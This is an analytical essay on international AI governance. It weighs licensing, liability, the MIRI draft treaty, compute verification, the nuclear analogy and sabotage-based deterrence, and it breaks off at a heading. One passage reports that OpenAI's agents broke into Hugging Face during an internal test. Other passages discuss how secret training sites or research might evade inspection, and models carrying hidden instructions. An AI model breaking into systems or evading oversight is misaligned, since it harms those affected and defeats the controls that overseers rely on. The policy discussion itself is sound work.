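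In September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, the Future of Life Institute proposed measures that governments could adopt separately. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), asked every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI systems, and to make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself, and a ban on sales by companies that don't meet basic safety requirements.

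Licensing works best in the countries where the leading developers are based. Other countries can still exclude those developers' products, which gives large markets influence over them. If complying with safety rules would cost a company 5% of its revenue, it might leave a country that supplied 1% of that revenue but not a group of countries that supplied 20%. Several importing countries could therefore put pressure on American developers together, even though President Trump has rejected international control of AI.

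But a country that bans an AI product can still be harmed if the developer loses control of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a foreign ban on selling the finished product would have offered no direct protection. To reduce this kind of risk, importing countries would have to make market access depend on how a company trains and tests its models at home. They could hardly check this without the cooperation of the company or its government.

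Liability also works better for smaller disasters. A company that creates a 1% chance of $100 trillion in damage should, in principle, expect to pay $1 trillion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Criminal penalties might make executives more careful about accidents that people survive, and some of the same precautions could prevent worse ones, but the threat of punishment is weakest for extinction.

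A government can slow its own companies if they are far enough ahead of the other leading country's, but only for a while. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner used this to argue for racing, saying the United States could later "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the US government would use its lead for safety, and that China would neither attack nor catch up in the meantime. They also expect that more efficient algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which would weaken both national rules and treaties.

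The length of a country's lead over foreign rivals limits how much it can delay AI development by itself. If its companies are a year ahead, it can delay them by up to a year before the rivals catch up, provided the rivals keep their own pace. In Gan's model, the common rule adds a delay of 51 months. An American law could produce that whole delay by itself only if the nearest foreign competitor were more than four years behind, or if that competitor's government also made it slow down.

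## Whether international rules would reduce the risk

The American lead in AI is probably much shorter than four years. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Short leads are a reason to act together, but a treaty could still fail to stop dangerous projects, or could stop them and cause more harm than it prevented.

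The draft is a good test of the premise that feasible measures would do more good than harm, because it is detailed and explicitly justified by the risk of extinction. In the preamble, governments would declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".

### A treaty against superintelligence

The draft would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

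| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes additional duties. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

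Under the draft, every member country would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them.

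The draft treaty would also restrict research, which few other proposals do. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. The treaty would therefore ban work on more efficient general-purpose training and on better AI chips, but would allow research on applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

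The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Enforcement would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips first.

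Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are unwilling to accept a halt now, so they outline gradual steps towards one. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about very large training runs, and test inspection methods. The limits would take effect only after these steps. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power.

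They concede that the treaty would have substantial drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that governments could abuse some of the powers the treaty would give them.

### The argument from 10%

Readers don't have to share MIRI's near-certainty about extinction to accept the case for the draft. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". They point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear plants and other hazards to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

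This means that people who consider MIRI far too pessimistic could accept their case, but a 10% risk supports a weaker conclusion than near-certainty does. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, nearly any delay is worth having. At 10%, whether a delay is worth having depends on what people would give up. On Jones's more cautious assumptions, a 10% risk is worth taking for doubled lifespans but not for wealth alone. A halt of decades also has to be better than a shorter one, and Scher and colleagues grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want the option of a longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. That uncertainty is a reason to write a treaty that governments can extend, but not to commit to decades at the outset.

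### Finding a hidden project

Any such agreement would fail if states could not check one another's promises, as the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues by comparison with nuclear disarmament. The biggest sites are the easiest to check, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. The table combines Scher and colleagues' views on smaller sites with their estimates of training times. The last column multiplies those times by a hundred.

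| H100s at a secret site | Chance of hiding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very poor | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably poor | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fairly good | 4 months | 32 years |

Inspectors could miss some small sites without the treaty failing, because its limit on training is meant to be well below the level of danger. A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and exceed that limit within two weeks. But to train a model a hundred times larger, the same site would have to stay secret for three years, with engineers, suppliers and electricians all keeping quiet.

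This safety margin lasts only as long as training methods stay the same. If they kept improving at the usual rate for two years, the three-year project would take about four months. The limits on chips therefore depend on the limits on research, which are much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of. But they admit that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that published work on detection could also help people evade it.

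The draft also has a political gap. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of the whole council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be a warning, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but two governments that distrust each other would probably want a stronger right to inspect.

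Inspectors would also have to know what declared chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. The most demanding audits, designed to catch an operator who is actively cheating, are not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of how declared chips are used, but does not address undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices inside chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

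Governments could develop some of these tools without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes starting with American export controls, which already require officials to find out where chips have gone. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Tests like this would help enforce existing law and show how well the methods work before any country relies on them for its security.

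Waiting could also make the draft's rules harder to enforce, because they mainly control training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that letting people run existing models seemed safe, because those models were not obviously able to do much towards creating superintelligence. According to METR, Anthropic's models may since have passed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. If running a model can replace much of the banned research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive and might be impossible.

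### What nuclear inspections can teach

People who think verification can work often point to the IAEA's nuclear inspections. Politicians often make the comparison too. In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules akin to those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The IAEA keeps accounts of the nuclear material that states declare, visits their facilities, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. It monitors over 700 facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

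*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how AI differs from nuclear technology. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Software changes quickly and is easy to copy. Once somebody publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), inspectors cannot collect the copies, a problem with no equivalent in nuclear technology. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. The destruction of Hiroshima also gave governments shared evidence of the nuclear danger, but they have no comparable agreement about AI.

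In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy says an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. These views may both be right, since auditors can examine a known developer before it releases a model, but that does little about copies already in circulation or a laboratory nobody has found.

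Inspecting hardware is one way around the problem of verifying software. Hatz cites a study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that verifying AI treaties might be no harder than verifying past nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Private companies' role in AI is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because states already regulate private industry to keep their treaty promises. The United States passed a law to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

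The history of nuclear diplomacy is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China might likewise object to a treaty that froze an American lead in AI. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by giving the two countries equal power, but that makes it harder for the United States and all other countries to accept.

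The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. Most people would still call the treaty a success, because many more countries could have acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues can't accept four exceptions to an AI treaty, because they believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone. By that standard, even an AI treaty as good as the nuclear one would eventually fail. It could still be worth having if it delayed superintelligence by ten years and researchers used that time to learn how to align such a system.

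Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the comparison fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear measure would not work for AI. The record supports inspecting chips and large data centres much more strongly than copying the IAEA as a whole.

### Four ways the world might respond

A treaty with serious gaps may still be better than the alternatives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four options. The world could build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and later use it to halt development. The US government could run a national project to reach superintelligence first and then control AI worldwide. Governments could continue with light regulation. Or rival states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

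| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher find only the off switch and halt acceptable. They think light regulation leaves companies racing one another, with security too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing their models. They also consider it unstable, because governments will not leave such a powerful technology to private companies for long. In their view, a national project would provoke rivals and leave little time for alignment. They list seven ways it could fail, including losing its lead, starting a war, creating a misaligned system and enabling a seizure of power at home. A project with an independent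 80% chance of avoiding each failure would have only a 21% chance of avoiding all seven.

The same arithmetic counts against a halt. It would require the United States and China to agree, other countries to join or be unable to compete, inspectors to find the chips, governments to control research, and scientists to solve alignment before the agreement collapsed. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of being met, multiplying them would give a 33% chance of meeting them all. The "low" ratings seem to describe a halt that is already working, while Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately, as a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would include the results of a failed halt, such as a secret race. The ratings are also the judgements of Barnett and Scher themselves, who both belong to the MIRI team that wrote the draft treaty.

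The distinction between an off switch and a halt is more persuasive than the ratings. An off switch is the ability to stop AI development, which governments could build without deciding to use it. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might reasonably oppose a halt today but want one to be possible if the evidence of danger became much stronger. An off switch would also help against terrorism or a runaway system that was dangerous but could not kill everyone. It would require governments to track chips, which is intrusive, but it would not require banning research or giving up new models in the meantime.

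### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that states would keep a promise to pause AI development. Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. They also argue that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that without the threat of force some would break the agreement.

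Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain states instead. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would face disaster whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, attack cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that foresaw this would not start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they believe it already exists. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site while workers were building it.

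The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because the states do not have to agree about the risk of extinction. In the earlier example of two states, the state that doubted the danger gained only 2 by rushing while the other was careful. If the worried state could threaten it with an expected loss of more than 2, the doubting state would be careful too.

Deterrence requires each state to see what the other is doing in time to stop it. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but bad enough for rival governments to get in. Each act of sabotage would also teach the victim how to prevent the next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A government might bomb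 a harmless data centre by mistake, or might not believe that its rival would risk a war over a computer program. And if both governments wanted the economic benefits and underestimated the danger, neither would sabotage the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They want states to explain in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody has to guess. They see the stand-off as a way to buy time for such arrangements, not as a permanent solution. These additions make their proposal a lot like the MIRI treaty, which also relies on the threat of attack. The main difference is that the treaty would first set numerical limits and give states a way to show compliance. Because that makes mistakes less likely, deterrence is better used to support an agreement than to replace one.

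### How the rules could add to the danger

A treaty might also do harm through threats of force. Suppose a ban would halve the risk of extinction but raise by one percentage point the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity. The added risk of war amounts to an expected loss of 0.1% of humanity. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the ban saves an expected 5%, which far outweighs that loss. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the 2023 debate project estimated, the ban saves only 0.06% and does more harm than good. This objection applies mainly to a ban. A licensing agreement could rely on sanctions and the loss of access to chips, since it would not treat every violation as a threat to human survival.

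Rules can also concentrate power. Under the draft, two governments would decide who could train models, see other countries' training data and veto changes to the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong for readers who think obedient superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but for those who think it is far away, the treaty would create a definite concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. Barnett and Scher also rate the danger of a permanent bad regime as medium even under their preferred plan. Licensing carries a milder version of this risk, because a regulator can favour large companies that can afford to comply, or punish the government's critics.

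Surveillance is a more serious concern under a research ban than under licensing, because a ban requires governments to watch people, while a licensing authority has to watch companies and large data centres. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the employment of scientists who used to work on restricted subjects. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but cite precedents such as American secrecy laws on nuclear weapons. Those laws cover a narrow subject, whereas about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and many of their methods have ordinary uses. Narrow definitions and independent courts would help, but some of the governments that would have to join have neither independent courts nor a free press, and they could use the treaty as an excuse to monitor anyone with technical skills.

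A ban might push development into secret military programmes, where outside researchers could not examine the systems and staff could not easily warn the public. Under a licensing system, states would have less reason to hide their projects. A hidden project would probably advance more slowly than today's companies do, because it has fewer chips, can't recruit openly and has to avoid attention. It is hard to predict whether it would also be more reckless. A ban would do most harm if cautious developers obeyed it, a reckless one ignored it, and the delay was too short to make anyone safer.

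The loss of benefits is the most certain harm. The draft exempts medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and people could still use existing models. But nobody knows how many discoveries would depend on more capable general systems, and a halt could last for decades. Safety research might also suffer if researchers learn most from studying advanced systems directly, as Bostrom expects. Scher and colleagues reply that relying on advanced AI to solve alignment is a gamble, because it requires building powerful systems before anyone knows whether they can be trusted. Licensing would delay some products but prevent only those that failed to meet the standard.

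### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* applies to licensing as well as bans. They oppose non-proliferation policies, which try to limit who can build or obtain powerful models. They think such policies will be hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think the policies make society more fragile. If regulation leaves only a few models, thousands of products will depend on them, and one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Windows in the 2000s. And if a model leaks anyway, a society that relied on restricting access will have prepared no other defence.

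Some researchers would rather strengthen defences where harm would occur than rely on international rules. Against hackers, this means using AI to help find and repair weaknesses in software. Against engineered diseases, it includes better screening of the laboratories and suppliers that an attacker would need. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses and whether or not anyone has broken a treaty.

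Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favour the attacker. Releasing a pathogen may be much cheaper than protecting everyone from it. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, AI could for a time attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. They also expect a superintelligence to invent methods that defenders have not imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly conclude that terrorists should not have access to the most dangerous models.

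The reply about pathogens is convincing, but it supports using both approaches. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting models that can design viruses would each stop some attackers the other missed. The reply about superintelligence persuades only people who already expect machines to become far more capable than the humans defending against them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, so they and MIRI disagree mainly about what society has to be resilient against.

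The warning that the treaty would be fragile still matters for people who accept MIRI's view. A secret project or a sudden improvement in training methods could defeat the treaty, leaving governments that had neglected other defences with no other protection. The draft does not exclude such defences, and its later stages include joint protection of critical infrastructure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection barely applies to shared science and incident reporting, because defenders need to know which attacks and accidents have happened elsewhere. Most of it also does not apply to common testing standards, provided that governments do not use them to decide who may build a model. Both measures carry smaller risks, since countries might learn dangerous techniques from each other's reports and weak tests might give false assurance. Governments can reduce those risks by keeping some details confidential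 and stating what a test cannot detect, without tracking researchers or threatening data centres.

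## The case for global governance without extinction risk

If AI could never cause human extinction, most of the disasters that experts predict would still be possible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. An expert who gave both estimates and then ruled out extinction would still see a 9% chance of a lesser catastrophe. Expected deaths would fall by a larger proportion, from 3.9% of humanity to 0.9% if each lesser catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

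The reason someone rejects the extinction claim also affects how much of the case for governance remains. A person who thinks humans are too scattered for AI to kill them all may still fear that it will take permanent control. If they instead think AI will never pursue its own goals, they can dismiss that fear too, but they still have to worry about what people will do with AI. Someone with either view could accept the six reasons below, because none of them depends on AI having its own goals.

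### Six other reasons

When somebody uses AI to attack computers or make a pathogen, the attacker, the company that built the model and the victims may all be in different countries. Only the company's government can easily require it to test the model before release. An attack can also spread beyond the country it targets. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it soon disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at over $10 billion. NotPetya did not use AI, but a model that finds weaknesses in software could let many more people attempt such attacks. These dangers are a reason for shared reporting, common tests and, for models that would help a novice make a pathogen, licensing. They give little reason to prohibit superintelligence, because that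 prohibition would not cover a small model trained on data about biological viruses.

Accidents can also spread because hospitals, banks and power companies around the world rely on the same few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted air travel on several continents. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause similar disruption, and AI agents can also cause damage outside the country where they run. Countries therefore have good reason to share incident reports and agree on tests, much as they share findings about air crashes. The case for licensing is weaker, because companies already lose customers and pay damages when their products fail. Licensing would help most where an accident could cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

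Military AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that slows down its own systems may fear it has become vulnerable, so it will want its rivals to slow theirs too. Hotlines, shared definitions and accident reports would help. Common tests would too, but armed forces will not readily show their rivals how their systems fail. Stricter rules would require verification, mainly of weapons and how commanders use them, so licensing companies that train large models would miss much of what needs to be checked.

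AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and programmers would let a small group run a country without needing many other people's cooperation. National law is a poor defence if that group controls the government, and a country with a large lead in AI could also coerce others. Publishing figures on who controls the most computing power would give other states some warning, and foreign inspectors could test models for hidden instructions to favour their owners. The danger of concentrated power is also the best reason, apart from extinction, to prohibit superintelligence. Someone may want to ban it because they believe it would obey its owner perfectly. But the strictest measures, such as the MIRI draft treaty, might also concentrate power.

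Unequal access is a problem for countries that have neither leading AI companies nor enough chips to train their own models. They depend on foreign suppliers, who can raise prices, withdraw a service or neglect local languages. A shared scientific body would give these countries expertise that few of them could afford alone, and could help them take part in designing common tests. Licensing and prohibition might make access more unequal by protecting the countries already ahead. Poorer countries probably most want computing power, training and cheaper access. The four-level scale includes none of these because it covers only ways of limiting risk.

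Incompatible national rules are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a company sells a model in 50 countries, and each requires its own set of tests, costing $2 million. Google could easily afford the $100 million total, but a small competitor could go bankrupt. If the countries agreed on one set of tests and accepted each other's results, the company would pay only once. This saving is a strong reason for common standards and a weaker reason for shared science, which would help governments agree on terms. It is not a reason to start licensing models, although countries that already do so might want to recognise each other's licences.

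| Reason | Why one country cannot deal with it alone | Shared science and reporting | Common tests | Licensing and verification | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Attackers, developers and victims may be in different countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidents that spread | Many countries use the same models | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Military instability | Neither side wants to hold back alone | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
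| Concentrated power | A government may be part of the problem | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unequal access | Few countries have the chips or companies | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Incompatible rules | Companies sell in many countries | Partly | Yes | No | No |

These ratings are rough judgements, and they leave out cost. The invented costs used earlier for the four measures give some idea of how much this matters. Suppose extinction is impossible and the only danger is an AI-assisted pandemic that costs the United States as much as Covid-19 did, about $16 trillion. Shared science and reporting would break even if the chance of such a pandemic within ten years were 0.6%, testing standards if it were 3%, and licensing if it were 18%. A prohibition would not be worth its cost even if the pandemic were certain, because it would cost $14.5 trillion and save $8 trillion by halving the risk.

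Licensing looks better if it removes half of the risk instead of a tenth, because it would then break even at 3.6%. The severity of the pandemic matters even more. A pandemic that killed a tenth of Americans would cost about $483 trillion at the official value of a statistical life, so licensing that removed only a tenth of the risk would break even at 0.6%, and a prohibition at 6%. But the figure for a prohibition assumes that banning superintelligence would halve the risk of a pandemic, which is doubtful if less capable models could also help an attacker.

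### Rules that are useful without AGI

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues more broadly that governments should regulate AI whether or not AGI ever arrives. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he attacks the view that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says this sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and getting ahead without rules makes a country safer.

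Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that dropped its rules might gain only a few months' advantage. He argues that well-designed rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. On security, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation easier in the near term, makes it easier for small groups to obtain biological weapons in the medium term, and increases the danger of losing control of AGI in the long term.

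The first two dangers do not depend on AGI. Abiri therefore concludes that whether it arrives "in five years, fifty years, or never, the same cost-benefit logic applies". Governments will have rules that make hacking and bioterrorism harder even if AGI never comes. If it does, they will also have experienced regulators and working inspection systems, which they could not build quickly.

The argument is strongest for measures that impose little burden. Abiri writes that a precautionary system would have few downsides if AGI never arrived, which is plausible for incident reporting but less so for a licensing system that delayed useful medicines. His evidence that rules don't hold back innovation is also indirect. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and he cites a survey in which 43% of organisations believed that AI governance would help them use AI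 on a larger scale. The survey measures what organisations expect from governance, which may differ from its effects. Abiri says he is not arguing for any particular regulatory approach, so he leaves open which of the four levels governments should choose.

He also relies on AGI more than his "or never" suggests. In his discussion of the long term, he says that AGI "offers no second chances" and that a misaligned system could not be recalled, patched or contained. A reader who rejects those claims can still accept his arguments about hacking and disease, but no longer has the strongest reason for controls before a system is in use.

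Abiri's evidence that AI spreads quickly makes international rules both more necessary and harder to enforce. They are more necessary because a country with strict rules may soon face foreign models with the abilities it restricts, and harder to enforce because more countries and companies have to comply. Competition can weaken rules even where nobody mentions extinction. Abiri points out that China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before publishing the final version in July 2023. China did keep security assessments and strict controls on content.

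### Different reasons for the same rule

Because the reasons for oversight vary, people could support the same measure without agreeing on why. In *Bridging the Gap*, the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) proposed this as a way for people worried about present harms to work with people worried about advanced AI. They call it an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do that leaves aside disagreement about the underlying theory.

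Stix and Maas think such agreements work well when people urgently need to deal with a practical problem but cannot soon resolve their disagreement. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Its drafters came from very different religious and political traditions and could agree on a list of rights more easily than on where rights come from.

Stix and Maas also argue that experts have more influence when they act together. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. In contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley made the field look split into two camps. Stix and Maas consider that a missed opportunity to involve politicians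 in the responsible development of nanotechnology. These cases make it plausible that public quarrels between experts can reduce their influence, though they are too few to establish a general rule.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas of AI policy where agreement might be possible: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let companies or governments monitor and manipulate people. For example, someone worried about criminals and someone worried about the open development of very advanced systems could both want researchers to consider misuse before they release their work.

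Stix and Maas recognise three weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may suddenly break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also discourage debate that would have led to a better policy. And if its supporters agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", they may have no actual policy. To avoid this last problem, Stix and Maas recommend tying the agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

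However, people who support global governance for different reasons can disagree about specific rules. A biologist who fears engineered pandemics and an alignment researcher who fears superintelligence might both support international licensing, but they would soon disagree about the threshold. The alignment researcher might require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable systems. The biologist would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do in biology, because a small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a virus while staying far below the computation limit.

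The biologist and the alignment researcher would also want the rules to cover different activities. The biologist mainly needs to control who can use a finished model. The alignment researcher wants controls to start during training, since a dangerous system might escape before anyone releases it. For the same reason, the alignment researcher could not accept an exemption for military systems like the one in the EU's AI Act, although governments would be much more willing to sign a treaty that included one.

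The biologist might let the licences lapse once vaccines, DNA screening and disease monitoring were good enough to contain an attack. Even then, the alignment researcher would keep the licences until somebody had shown how to control a superintelligence. If a country broke the rules, the biologist might support trade sanctions, because one more unlicensed model would make an attack only somewhat more likely. The alignment researcher might think that a single violation could kill everyone and support bombing the data centre, which the biologist could reasonably regard as more dangerous than the violation.

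The biologist and the alignment researcher may disagree most about how much to spend on licensing. Suppose the biologist expects it to prevent $500 billion of damage to the United States over ten years, and the alignment researcher expects it to prevent $50 trillion. Both would support a system that cost $290 billion. If stricter inspections raised the cost to $2.9 trillion, only the alignment researcher would still support it.

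Negotiators could reduce some of these conflicts by setting separate thresholds for biology and for general ability, and by requiring members to renew the treaty every few years. They could do less to resolve disagreements about enforcement and how much members should give up, because people's views on both depend directly on how bad they think a failure would be. An incompletely theorized agreement is therefore a good basis for incident reporting and common tests, a fragile one for licensing, and a poor one for a prohibition.

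### The decision on autonomous weapons

Military AI, one of the areas that Stix and Maas suggested, has since become a real example. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

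The dispute that Jurist describes was about whether existing laws of war are adequate when a machine chooses the target, not about extinction. Russia argued that these laws already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary standards. Most participating governments thought that the existing laws did not anticipate automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

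Organisations with different concerns joined the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they did not have to agree about superintelligence to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force for humanitarian reasons. The Future of Life Institute supports binding rules on autonomous weapons and also wants a ban on superintelligence. In 2021, Stix and Maas named the institute as part of a coalition that combined short-term and long-term concerns.

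They did not get it. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

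The decision is good evidence that states will begin international work on AI for reasons other than extinction risk. It is much weaker evidence that those reasons can produce binding rules, and ten years of talks suggest that they create little urgency. But a belief in extinction risk might not have helped. Russia and the United States resisted limits on weapons they may want to use, and under a consensus rule either could have blocked a treaty on superintelligence in the same way.

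Rules on autonomous weapons would also be a limited precedent for the other measures, because they would restrict what armed forces may do with AI but not how capable it becomes. A government could accept such rules and still oppose licences for training large models.

### Urgency

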